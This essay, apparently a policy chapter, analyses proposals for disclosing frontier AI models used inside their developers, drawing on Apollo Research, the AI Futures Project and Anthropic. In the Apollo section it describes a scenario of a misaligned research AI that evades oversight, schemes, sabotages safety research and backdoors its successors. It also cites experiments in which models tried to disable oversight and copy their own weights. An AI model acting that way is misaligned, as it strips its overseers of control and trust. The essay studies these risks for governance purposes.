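The submissions can be read as lobbying for light rules. OpenAI tied its cooperation to contracts, protection from liability and relief from state law. Platformer, whose author disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, described the filings as wish lists and noted that OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek's success to justify policies they already wanted. Google offered no evidence for its claim that broad disclosure brings little public benefit.

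OpenAI's offer had outside defenders. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* argued that a patchwork of restrictive state laws could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. This argument supports a single national rule, which could still be mandatory.

The concern about immature tests was probably sincere. The Frontier Model Forum called the science of AI safety and security "still nascent" and said many questions remained about how to test advanced models. Google argued that technical standards often keep up with the technology better than thresholds written into law. The model o1-mini is a good example, since SB 1047 would almost certainly have missed it. Ball had shared the companies' worry about secrets while he was still at a think tank.

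But these concerns are mostly about how to write a disclosure rule rather than whether to have one. A law can allow redactions or have companies send sensitive details to the government in confidence, as the Foundation for American Innovation's proposal could have done. Officials could leak those details or hackers could steal them, so it may be wise to leave out training methods altogether. Immature tests are a good reason not to set passing scores in law, but a company doesn't need a mature test to report how its staff are using an unreleased model. The insistence on voluntary arrangements is easier to explain by commercial interest.

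Political tactics could also explain some of this, since a company that favored mandatory disclosure may have seen no point in asking this administration for it. In Platformer's view, Anthropic was disguising its worries about AI risk in the language of national security to get a hearing. Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law that July, and OpenAI and Google had both proposed plans for federal legislation by 2026. The March submissions may therefore reflect what developers thought they could get from the White House more than what they would accept.

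## Apollo Research's April 2025 recommendations on internal deployment

In April 2025, Apollo Research published a long report on the risks of using unreleased models inside a company. The developers' submissions to the White House a month earlier had not discussed these risks. In the report, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predicted that companies building the most advanced systems would use them internally before anyone else could, and wrote that this stage appeared to have no governance. They wanted companies to describe such systems to selected employees and officials by the time staff begin using them.

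### What counts as internal deployment

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as giving access to an AI system, or allowing its use, "exclusively for the developing organization". The definition sets no minimum time and does not depend on the system's purpose, so it covers both a model that staff try out for a month before release and one that does the company's research for years and never goes on sale. The users can be other AI systems. However, the recommendations apply only to frontier systems with broad capabilities.

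Read literally, the word "exclusively" meant that the definition stopped covering Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when Anthropic gave the model to outside partners. Anthropic's own staff were using it heavily at the time, and the risks inside the company were the same as before. It is also unclear whether testing counts as internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) separates internal deployment from development, when a tool is not yet operational. On that reading, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test may not have been deployed.

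Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep more of their best systems for internal use. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labor. If a system gave a company with hundreds of researchers the equivalent of tens of millions, the company might earn far more from using the system than from selling access to it. Releasing the system would also give rivals the same help.

There was little evidence for this trend in 2025, as Apollo Research acknowledged. OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT half a year before ChatGPT came out. But both companies only delayed release and went on to sell their models. A better example was Safe Superintelligence, a startup that plans no product before a safe superintelligence. The evidence was stronger by late 2026, when it included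 Anthropic's Model 2 and the unreleased models that Axios described. However, companies and their employees have mostly cited safety or experimentation as the reason for not releasing models, rather than an advantage over rivals.

Internal systems may also have fewer safeguards. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and a company may let an internal system change code, start training runs or alter the software that monitors it. Customer complaints and concern for its reputation push a company to make its products safe, but this pressure is weaker for systems that customers never see.

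### The two risk scenarios

In one scenario, Stix and colleagues imagine an AI system that automates research and speeds up progress. They assume that algorithms currently improve threefold a year, so that a year from now a company could match today's performance with a third of the computation. The AI system raises the improvement to ninefold a year. That is threefold every six months, so the company makes a year's progress in half the time. This doubles the speed of progress, although they call it a tripling. At three times the speed, algorithms would improve 27-fold a year, and a year's progress would take four months. Even the doubling would meet one of the conditions in Anthropic's 2026 threshold for automated research.

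At that pace, a company would replace its AI researcher with a better one as soon as it could, leaving people little time to check each new system. Suppose one of these systems is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developer intended. The company has told it to improve AI research, and it starts by cutting training costs to a third. The company is impressed and gives it more computing power and freedom. The system then runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its instructions. Each time it gets more done by quietly working around one of these, its success reinforces the habit. It gradually comes to seek resources, avoid oversight and protect its own goal, and it hides all this from the people who could stop it. Apollo calls such covert pursuit of misaligned goals scheming.

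Because the company uses this system to build the next one, the system can pass on its flaws. It can tamper with the training data, plant hidden weaknesses in its successors and sabotage the safety research that might expose them. The successors then take over the work of building new systems. By the time anyone notices, millions of copies could be running throughout the company, and the developers might be unable to regain control.

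There was already evidence for parts of this scenario. In controlled experiments, models had slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable oversight and tried to copy what they believed were their own weights to another server. But nobody had shown a system sustaining such behavior through months of real research. The scenario also depends on the company continuing to reward the workarounds without noticing them. That seems plausible to me if the company measures results and rarely checks how the system achieved them.

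In the other scenario, the system may do exactly what it is told, and the danger comes from the people who control it. If AI systems can improve one another through software alone, a company could make enormous progress without building the data centers that outsiders would usually notice. It could then enter one industry after another with AI workers that run around the clock, faster than regulators could respond. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the newest system who start using it for their own ends, perhaps without having planned to. Eventually they have the means to manipulate the public or take over automated military systems. They would need only a handful of people, whereas a traditional coup needs the cooperation of many, any of whom might refuse.

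This scenario is more speculative. It depends on progress continuing without much additional hardware. If research turns out to need huge experiments, outsiders could notice them. Ball and Kokotajlo had voiced a similar fear six months earlier.

### Precedents in other industries and in law

Several US industries have to satisfy a regulator long before they sell anything. A laboratory needs a federal certificate to possess the Ebola virus, and must submit plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. Pesticide makers need a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to test an unregistered product. A company that wants to try out a new chemical on a few customers has to persuade the EPA that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and state how much it will make and how many people it will expose. Experimental aircraft and test reactors also need permission. The rules for chemical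 research are looser than Stix and colleagues suggest in their summary. A manufacturer that makes small quantities solely for research does not have to notify the EPA, though it must assess the health risks and warn employees who may come into contact with the substance. The chemical industry is therefore a good precedent for informing staff about an internal system, but a weaker one for informing the government about research.

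Stix and colleagues also examined more than 20 enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" often means more than release. Three federal bills from the 2023–2024 Congress define a deployer to include a company that operates AI for itself. Colorado's AI Act defines deploying a high-risk system as using it.

But a broad definition does little for transparency if the duties attached to it concern something else. Apollo Research gives an example, based on a Washington State bill, of an internal system that assigns tasks to a developer's research engineers. The bill would forbid the system to discriminate among the engineers, but the developer could comply without telling anyone that AI was doing its research. Later in 2025, California and New York passed laws that expressly mention internal use.

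The EU's AI Act, the most important of these texts, applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues treated the Act's exception for scientific research as part of a recital, an introductory passage that cannot override the binding articles. But the exception also appears in Article 2(6), which is binding. In December 2025, Pistillo examined that article in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* and called the Act's coverage of internal deployment an "open question".

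Pistillo argues that the exception is narrow. It covers only systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research, and the Act treats research aimed at products differently. He distinguishes the two by the scale and purpose of the work, an approach borrowed from EU rules on chemicals. A small model built to demonstrate a dangerous behavior in the laboratory would be exempt, while a system that makes training more efficient would not. He concedes that the line is blurry, since a new learning method might be a scientific discovery one year and the basis of a product the next. Under another passage of the Act, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could rely on that passage too, although a model that builds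 the company's next product seems fairly essential to me.

Even if the EU AI Act applies to internal deployment, it may lead to little disclosure about it. Kwon and Casper find that the EU's code of practice requires a detailed report when a developer places a model on the market, but that the main document covering internal systems is the company's general safety framework.

### The recommended layers

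Stix and colleagues expect any single safeguard to have holes, so they propose several that companies can stack:

- Companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use. They test a system before staff get access, especially for scheming, and restrict it or keep it out of use if the results are bad enough.
- An internal usage policy states which employees, and which AI systems, may use a model and for what. Security researchers might get full access and the sales team none.
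- Two bodies oversee internal deployment. A team of employees runs the tests and enforces the restrictions, and a more independent board decides whether the company may use the system at all.
- The company discloses information about the system to selected people.
- The company and the government plan together for emergencies.

The board would receive the team's report, could demand more tests or outside advice, and would write the usage policy for each system it approved. Apollo Research prefers a board of outside experts, who would have fewer conflicts of interest than employees. If systems became a national security concern, officials from a government agency could serve instead.

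For emergencies, the company would write a safety case before staff use the system and share it with the government when national security is at stake. Any event that undermines the safety case would count as an incident and trigger a response plan held by a government agency. A third party would run an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, though Apollo Research warns against relying on it alone.

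Apollo Research has a financial interest in some of the report's recommendations. The report recommends that qualified experts test for scheming, which is Apollo's specialty. Apollo has run tests for all the major AI companies and generally asks clients to pay market rates. It refuses payment that depends on the results and excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from testing that company's models. These rules protect individual tests from bias better than they protect Apollo's advice about how much testing is needed.

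### Who would learn what

Stix and colleagues propose "targeted transparency", aimed mainly at the employees who may use a system and at selected government agencies. Both groups would get a system card by the time internal use begins. Much like the card for a released model, it would describe what the system can do and what safety work the company has done.

Employees would also see the usage policy. Many of them know only their own part of the company, and Apollo Research wanted them to understand what they were working with and how the company planned to use it. Reading the policy might also make them better whistleblowers, since they could recognize a breach of it.

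If internal deployment became a matter of national security, a government agency would see not only the card and the usage policy but also the results of dangerous-capability tests, the safeguards the company had applied, the oversight rules and the emergency plan. Officials could then prepare for abilities that the public had not yet encountered. Apollo Research suggests that in the most serious cases an agency might be able to veto some of the company's decisions.

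The general public could learn which capability thresholds apply to internal systems, who sits on the board and how oversight works, but little or nothing about a particular model. Apollo Research's main reason is that publishing more could intensify the race between companies. A rival that learns of a breakthrough may cut corners to catch up, and may get a hint of how to do so.

Apollo's plan is nearly the reverse of Ball and Kokotajlo's 2024 proposal, in which the public hears about a major new capability but the company's name may stay secret. Officials would learn far more under Apollo's plan, including who uses a system and for what, as well as what it can do. They would also learn it earlier, and in the case of Mythos Preview an agency would have had a system card six weeks before Anthropic published one.

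I find the case for secrecy weaker in the second scenario, where the danger is that a few people gain power unnoticed. Telling a few officials helps only if they are willing and able to resist, and they might prefer to share the power, especially if the company is offering them a military advantage. Ball and Kokotajlo had objected to this situation, in which perhaps only a few senior officials know what a company has built. A short public notice that a company had passed a threshold would reveal little to rivals about its methods and would give legislators and journalists a reason to ask questions.

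### What companies could decline to do

Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to companies. They say this reflects the limited scope of their work, not a claim that companies are the best place to intervene. They suggest that governments could offer companies help with security, energy supplies and permits in exchange for information. OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for such help in March 2025.

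A company that found these offers unattractive could ignore the plan. One that adopted it would still appoint the board, and could overrule or replace it later. Apollo acknowledges this and points to OpenAI, where the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and lost most of its members when he returned within days. The board would also decide what to share outside the company. An agency cannot easily object to missing information about a system it has never heard of. Kwon and Casper likewise note that regulators have no independent way to find out which internal systems exist.

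The companies most likely to accept such a board may be the ones that need it least. If competition is as fierce as Apollo Research believes, a company that waits for its board's approval risks falling behind one that does not. This is a strong argument for making at least the disclosure mandatory.

Even a willing company would find it hard to decide when an internal model needs a new system card. A release is a definite event, but staff can adjust an internal model every week and connect it to new tools, as Kwon and Casper note. The April report suggests that the team regularly update the board on systems that change, but it does not specify how much change requires a new system card.

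Some companies had already adopted parts of the plan. Stix and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which covered important agents "deployed only internally", and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was meant to keep models safe for employees to use and had a threshold for automated research. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview in February 2026 went further because it took place before wide internal use, as Apollo had recommended, but the review was internal and did not include the independent board.

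### Disclosure tied to automated research

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), also published in April, proposed telling governments about internal systems only when a particular danger arises. It reported what 20 experts had agreed on at a two-day workshop. Its authors came from both Western and Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. The paper and Apollo's report were not fully independent, since Pistillo took part in the workshop and Clymer gave feedback on Apollo's report.

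Clymer and colleagues set two thresholds. A company reaches the first when AI agents automate most of its research and engineering. They define this as the point where giving up the agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. By then, they argue, the company should thoroughly understand how its systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computers.

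A company reaches the second threshold when AI agents could, within about a year, improve enough to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They would have to do this with less than 100 times the computation that leading developers use for training, and with help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. By that point, companies should rapidly disclose to their home governments any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, including risks from systems that only staff use. They should also have security strong enough to stop thieves, and the AI systems themselves, from taking the software out of the company.

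The recommendation on disclosure therefore applies at the second threshold, and a company could automate most of its research without reaching it. Apollo thinks the second threshold may never be reached and proposes no specific way to measure it. It describes both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". In effect they are deadlines for having safeguards in place, and Apollo estimated that most of the safeguards would take more than two years to prepare.

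The plan from Clymer and colleagues would burden companies less than Apollo's, because they would report only catastrophic risks, not describe every important internal system. It would also give governments less warning, because a government that first heard from a company once a catastrophic risk had appeared would have missed the period in which AI was gradually taking over the research. The plan partly addresses this by having officials continuously test internal models and interview or survey technical staff. At the time, the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external release. Clymer and colleagues also thought governments might need new legal powers to intervene quickly, a subject Apollo mostly left for later.

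### Apollo's later governance work

Apollo has continued to press governments on internal deployment. Its *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* describes meetings with CAISI, the EU's AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and the offices of members of Congress. It also lists a Time article about transparency, written with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. In 2024, Apollo had proposed that developers tell government institutes about "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Such reports could give officials earlier notice than a threshold for the dangerous ability itself.

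In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) turned to how governments can prepare for losing control of an AI system. In 2026 Apollo focused more on automated research. *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (Apollo Research, June 2026) traces how handing research to AI systems could lead to loss of control. In *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo Research (2026) announced an office in Washington and said it would focus for the rest of the year on "AI Handoff", its term for the process by which people give AI systems significant power to make decisions.

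## The AI Futures Project: from public reporting to fully open research

Apollo Research wanted to keep most details of internal models from the public, partly because news of a breakthrough could make rivals race harder. Kokotajlo had once believed much the same. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025, the same month as Apollo's report), he explained why he had changed his mind. By July 2026, he and his colleagues were proposing to open almost all frontier AI research to the public.

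### The case against secret AGI

Kokotajlo thought there was a good chance that a company would train AGI before 2030. He guessed that three to nine months usually passed between a company developing a frontier capability and the public hearing about it, and he expected the gap to grow. He thought executives would keep quiet for fear of a public backlash, faster competition and perhaps a government order to stop. Secrecy would also become easier, because AI would do much of the research and fewer people would need to know. Meanwhile, the company would be using the system to build stronger ones.

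He gave no data for the estimate. GPT-4 was used internally for six months, which fits the estimate, and Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks, which is shorter than he estimated. But neither figure includes any time between the capability first appearing in training and staff getting the model.

Under such secrecy, a few dozen people would have to make the system safe and judge whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of company leaders and executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. These leaders and officials might have to decide whether an AI should side with the company or the government in a conflict, or whether to spend a lot of time and money retraining a system so that people could monitor its thoughts.

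Kokotajlo expected the White House to know about the secret project even if the company's leaders had bad motives. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew would probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor. This is a problem for the confidential channel that Kokotajlo and Ball had described in 2024, because its reports would have gone to a body in the executive branch.

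Kokotajlo thought the most likely outcome was a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believed to be safe. Some alignment failures are easy to fix because the system does not hide them. In others, the system tries to stop people from noticing or correcting the problem. One such failure could be catastrophic if the system is more capable than those people and has wide access. He expected hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few failures of this second kind.

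Even if the system did what its developers wanted, they could use it to take over the government, a danger Apollo Research raised the same month. They might start smaller, for example by asking their AI how to avoid a trial for earlier reckless decisions. This part of the argument does not depend on alignment being hard and, if anything, is more worrying if alignment is easy, because an obedient system will carry out a bad order.

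### Why he changed his mind about openness

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would set off a race, which someone would win by neglecting safety or by using AGI to seize power. By 2025 he believed that companies were already racing about as hard as they could, so announcing a milestone would make little difference. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what was happening whether or not the American public knew. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

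He had also hoped that responsible people would reach AGI first and keep it away from bad people, but he now expected so much chaos that even well-meaning people would feel tempted to abuse their power. He had seen openness as a choice between publishing a model's weights and telling the public nothing. He now thought the public could know what the best systems can do, and scientists could study them, without terrorists getting the weights.

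Kokotajlo wrote that he was not confident in this argument, and that he was less confident still in any particular set of policies. His suggestions began with chief executives publicly promising not to train AGI in secret. Voluntary commitments and government rules would then make the promise hard to break unnoticed. He gave these examples:

- Once its models reach a certain score on chosen benchmarks, a company publishes its best internal results on all the capability measures of interest.
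- At least ten thousand outside researchers get closely monitored access to every model still in use inside the company, so that they can look for flaws and do alignment research.
- The company publishes a safety case explaining why it does not think it is endangering the public, keeps it up to date and invites comments. Employees can criticize it in public without asking permission.

He also endorsed the proposal he had written with Ball, but the 2025 measures would go further than that proposal. Under them, outside researchers could have used Anthropic's Model 2 because staff were using it, even if it had not crossed a threshold. Anthropic would still not have had to report how much of its research the model was doing, but the outside researchers could have tested the model's research ability.

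The public scores are probably the weakest of these measures. Kokotajlo did not specify the benchmarks or the score that would trigger the duty, and benchmarks become less useful over time, as Anthropic found with Model 2. Researcher access would stay useful longer because researchers could devise new tests. It would also be a major change from current practice, since OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments in November 2026 involved only four organizations.

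### Whether disclosure speeds up rivals

Kokotajlo conceded that some bad actors would learn things sooner, but he thought companies and officials tended to exaggerate this drawback. A safety case does not help a rival go faster, he argued, and China would know most of the rest through spying and hacking.

A commenter on the essay doubted that the Manhattan Project was a good guide to competition among American companies, which are probably worse at spying on one another than the Soviet Union was at spying on the project. Scores, model access and employees' public remarks could show rivals which research was working and help them raise money for it. Rivals could also train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation.

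Another commenter replied that these are good reasons for a company not to disclose on its own, but that a rule for the whole industry would have different effects. The case for such a rule depends on whether companies in a closer race would spend less on safety, and whether this would outweigh the benefits of a better-informed public. Investors and people in the industry mostly know what is going on already, but the public hears the same claims without credible sources and can dismiss them as hype.

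The first commenter was sympathetic to the idea that transparency would increase spending on safety, but worried that the companies that guard their secrets best may also be the ones that care most about safety. In that case, disclosure would help reckless companies at the expense of careful ones.

Nobody in this exchange had measured the speedup, and its size probably depends on what a company discloses. Rivals can learn from a high score that something is possible. Access to the model lets them study how it behaves and perhaps copy some of its abilities, although the company could limit how much each researcher uses it and check a sample of the conversations.

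### The AI 2040 plan

The AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal, *AI 2040*, went much further. It is a long scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down AI development, and as a result superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at everything) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list.

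Under Plan A, governments would prevent rapid recursive self-improvement, open up AI research and let more companies and countries catch up with the leaders. If the agreement collapsed, they would destroy the computing capacity built since it began. Kokotajlo told the legal publication Lawfare in August 2026 that open research is in some sense the foundation of the deal. The two governments do not trust each other, so each needs to see for itself that the other is complying.

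The proposal assumes a US–China agreement, control over the supply of new chips, and foreign inspectors inside data centers, so it goes far beyond a minimal transparency rule that one country could add to its existing laws. Developers would also have to reveal most of what they know about building AI, which is their main advantage over competitors.

Whatever the level of openness, the authors want each government to be able to verify what the other is doing, model weights to be safe from foreign states, and the public to keep its access to frontier models. They compare four options:

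| Option | Who can see the research | New training runs | Share of algorithmic progress likely to leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everything is open to anyone | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site; the public may get redacted reports | Yes | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only researchers and auditors who stay on site | Yes | About 14% |
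| Shut it all down | There is no large-scale research to see | No | None, because there are no new algorithms |

Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded area but can go home, and the AI Futures Project expects most leaks to come from what the researchers remember. Algorithmic security would stop them from leaving or communicating with anyone outside, so everyone else would have to trust the auditors confined with them. A halt is part of a different plan in the scenario, Plan S, which the project takes seriously but does not recommend.

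### How fully open research would work

The AI Futures Project prefers total research transparency, which depends on separating the data centers that serve customers from those that do research. Inference data centers would run finished models from an approved list and answer customers' requests, mostly in private, as they do today. Limits on the connections between chips could make these centers very inefficient for training. Companies would train models and run experiments only in research data centers, which they would still own but American and Chinese monitors would watch.

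Each research center would keep its information in three databases:

- A closed database holds the model weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive items. Nobody can look at it directly, including the company's own researchers.
- An internal database holds nearly everything else, such as code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI systems. Only people on site can read it directly.
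- A public database records everything that goes into or out of the center.

Anyone could request material from the internal database, or have an AI search it and write a report. The answer would also go into the public database. Members of the public could buy computing time in the center and run experiments on partly trained models, with the same access as the company's researchers.

The center could send out only about one megabyte of data a second, and people would bid for a share of this at auction. The cap is mainly meant to stop people from smuggling out model weights, which are very large files. The cap alone would only slow a theft. If a model had a trillion parameters and each took one byte, a thief with the whole connection could extract it in about 12 days. But the thief would have to disguise the data, because anyone could inspect what left the center. Finished models would travel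 to the inference centers over a much faster connection, which would need its own protection.

AI systems that do AI research would have to run inside the research centers under the strictest controls. Their prompts, code and written reasoning would go into the internal database, and anyone could request them. This would show outsiders more about automated research than any of the earlier proposals would have.

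Other internal use would be harder for outsiders to see. The plan treats most corporate work as lower-risk and gives it much the same privacy as customer use, although only models behind the frontier could run without any records. An executive who asked a model how to avoid prosecution, as Kokotajlo had feared in 2025, would probably look like an ordinary user. Outsiders therefore might not learn what a company's leaders were asking a model to do, even though they could find out whether the company had trained a hidden loyalty into it.

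### Why the authors accept the leaks

The authors, who are not security experts, call their leakage estimates very rough and would like experts to make better ones. They estimate that about a third of algorithmic progress would not leak even with total research transparency, because some progress comes from better training data that stays in the closed database. If these estimates are about right, nearly half of algorithmic progress would leak even without that transparency once researchers can go home, and full openness would add only about 20 percentage points.

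The proposal would have both countries restrict the search for better algorithms to reduce the damage from leaks. Most improvement would then come from larger training runs, and a covert project would have fewer new secrets to use.

They accept the remaining leaks because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects. Officials would have to decide whether a new design was safe to develop. If only the company and a few auditors knew the details, officials would depend heavily on people with a financial interest in the answer. If the details were public, academics, nonprofits and other companies could look for mistakes, and competitors would have a strong motive to find them. The public could also see whether a government was enforcing its rules fairly or punishing a company it disliked.

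Openness could also change which methods are worth developing. Current models do much of their reasoning in written text, which people can monitor. A model that reasoned in "neuralese", an internal form that people cannot read, might be more efficient but harder to control. Each company now has a reason to develop this method before its competitors do, but much less reason if competitors could see and copy it immediately. A commenter on *AI 2040* thought it overstated this effect, because the first company to develop the method would still have an advantage.

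The authors acknowledge that openness could discourage some safety research, since companies would have to publish any bad behavior they found.

### Objections to publishing algorithms

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* feared that someone would discover an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that open research would give it to everyone. The commenter wanted to treat advanced AI knowledge more like nuclear secrets, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for sharing it. Under this proposal, American and Chinese officials would work in each other's laboratories. This would slow research drastically, which the commenter saw as the main benefit.

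The project replied that such restrictions would probably damage public understanding of AI's risks, but that it was open to them if they gained enough political support. Another participant asked how the arrangement would stay stable once both governments knew the algorithm, since either could use it in secret. The commenter conceded that extinction would still be very likely at that point, and said the restrictions were mainly a way to buy time.

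In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo argued that covert projects would lack computing power. He estimated that about 99 percent of the computing useful for AI progress is in large data centers, which governments could require companies to declare. A secret project using the remainder, he argued, would progress more slowly than the open ones. If a project that small could reach superintelligence in two years, he added, today's largest companies could probably do it in months, which would make the present race even more dangerous than it looks.

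That is a good argument for regulating large data centers, but a government could regulate them and still keep the algorithms secret. The argument also does not fully answer another worry from the comments on AI 2040, that new techniques could make existing open-weight models dangerous. Anyone can download these models, so a small group might improve one without paying to train it from scratch.

Another commenter pointed out that open research works against efforts to protect AI companies from hackers, and that nobody can make published research secret again. Given so much uncertainty, the commenter preferred a plan that people could later amend. This seems to me the most serious objection, because the plan's safeguard does not address it. If the agreement collapsed, governments could destroy the new chips, but everyone would still have the algorithms.

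### Auditors as a fallback

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that total research transparency was probably the least likely part of Plan A. He did not expect companies to accept it voluntarily, but thought the American and Chinese governments could make them. The AI Futures Project put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent.

Some of Kokotajlo's coauthors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He said he would be very happy with independent auditors who could check a company's answers against its records. But the company or the government might corrupt them, and they could make mistakes that a wider group of experts would catch. If they came once a month, the company could also do as it liked between visits.

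A METR employee described the limits of current audits in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about the risk of losing control of AI. Every question needed an obvious connection to misalignment, so METR could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the material. Once the group could talk to more people, those people raised many points it had not considered. A friend of the employee compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door.

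The author would welcome total research transparency but calls it "a very tall order". It would eliminate extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The author expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop. Since METR would have less to do if all research were public, its employee's support for full openness is unlikely to be self-serving.

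### What the United States could do first

Kokotajlo told Lawfare he regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the United States and China reach a deal. Congress passes an "AI Transparency Act" in 2027, but he described it as a modest reform that leaves the race much as it was. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, because China would then be more likely to take an American offer seriously, and the United States would benefit from the rules even if negotiations took too long.

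*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Marsh on the project's blog, had proposed a smaller first agreement in which the two countries would share information about AI progress and verify each other's large data centers, without yet limiting what either could build.

For the near term, Kokotajlo recommended protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to publish their model specifications, both of which he and Ball had proposed in 2024. He also wanted companies to tell the public more about how they train their models, and to tell government auditors even more. Like these recommendations, the 2025 measures on outside access and public safety cases would not need a treaty.

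He also favored limiting the share of computing that companies use for research, perhaps to 20 percent, with the rest serving customers. To enforce the limit, officials would need to know how much computing each company devotes to research, including work on models it never releases.

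## Anthropic's frameworks of July 2025 and June 2026

Anthropic proposed rules for frontier developers in July 2025 and again in June 2026. Neither proposal would require developers to give officials the figure on research computing that Kokotajlo wanted them to have. The 2025 proposal deals mainly with deployed models and does not define deployment. The 2026 proposal names automated AI research as a risk and would cover some models that only the developer's staff use, though the developer would have considerable discretion over which ones.

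### The July 2025 rules

Anthropic published its first proposal on July 7, 2025, and wrote it so that a state, the federal government or an international body could adopt it. The accompanying announcement, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), describes the proposal as an interim step until industry, governments and academics agree on safety standards, which could take months or years. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would backfire because evaluation methods go out of date within months. A modest proposal also suited the Trump administration, which Axios noted was not interested in strict rules.

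Anthropic's two-page *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would apply to companies developing frontier models, which lawmakers would define by some combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. The framework contains no figures, but in the announcement Anthropic gave examples it had discussed internally: annual revenue of about $100 million, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year.

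A company above the thresholds would have to write and follow a Secure Development Framework, Anthropic's name for a safety framework. It would set out:

- which models it applies to
- how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including its standards, tests and safeguards
- how the company can change the framework
- which corporate officer is responsible for it
- how employees can raise concerns, and how the company protects them from retaliation.

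The company would post this document on its website, certify that it was complying, and keep old versions for at least five years. Before deploying a frontier model, it would have to confirm separately that it had put the framework into practice.

A system card would be due "at the time of deployment" of a new model, or when the company added a substantial new capability to an existing one. It would summarize the tests, the results and any safeguards that the framework required. In both documents the company could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would endanger the public or the security of the model, provided it briefly identified and justified each omission. "Confidential business information" is broad enough that it could probably cover most facts about how a company's staff use AI.

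Companies would not be allowed to lie about whether they were following their frameworks, and a state or federal attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations. But a company would have 30 days to correct a violation, so one that had failed to publish a system card could presumably publish it in that time and pay no penalty.

### Whether the 2025 rules cover internal use

The announcement suggests that Anthropic used "deployment" to mean release. In it, Anthropic wrote that published frameworks would keep people informed about "the AI models deployed today", and that other developers had adopted similar policies "while releasing frontier models". On this reading, a developer would never have to publish a system card for a model it didn't release. If deployment includes use by staff, Anthropic would have had to publish a card for Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026,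 when internal use began, rather than in April. A court might have to choose between these readings, and a company facing a penalty would argue that deployment means only release.

The rule on the framework is broader. A company would have to publish the framework under which it is "currently developing and evaluating models", including models still in training. Because the framework must identify the models it applies to, publishing it could reveal that an unreleased model exists, though a company could avoid this by describing its models as a class.

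The proposal covers two kinds of catastrophic risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and significant harm from models that act autonomously against the intent of their developers and users. The scheming research system in Apollo Research's scenario would belong in the second group, so a company would have to explain how it assesses that danger. A model that speeds up research as instructed, or one that helps a few executives gain power, would not belong there because it is not acting against anyone's intent. Anthropic did not mention automated research in either document.

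The public could therefore read a company's procedures for its internal models, but would probably not learn what a particular unreleased model could do or what staff were using it for.

Employees might know, but they would have limited protection. Anthropic wanted a ban on false statements partly so that existing whistleblower protections would cover people who reported them. The ban would help someone who revealed that a company was lying about its framework, but it would do little for the worried employee in Kokotajlo's 2024 example, whose company may not have lied or broken any rule.

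### The June 2026 rules

By June 2026, California and New York had passed transparency laws, and Anthropic wanted something stronger. When it announced a donation to Public First Action, a political group, it wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" because models were advancing so fast. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) added independent evaluation, security requirements and several options for letting a government block dangerous models. The Next Web headlined its article *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, but the disclosure rules have more to do with internal use.

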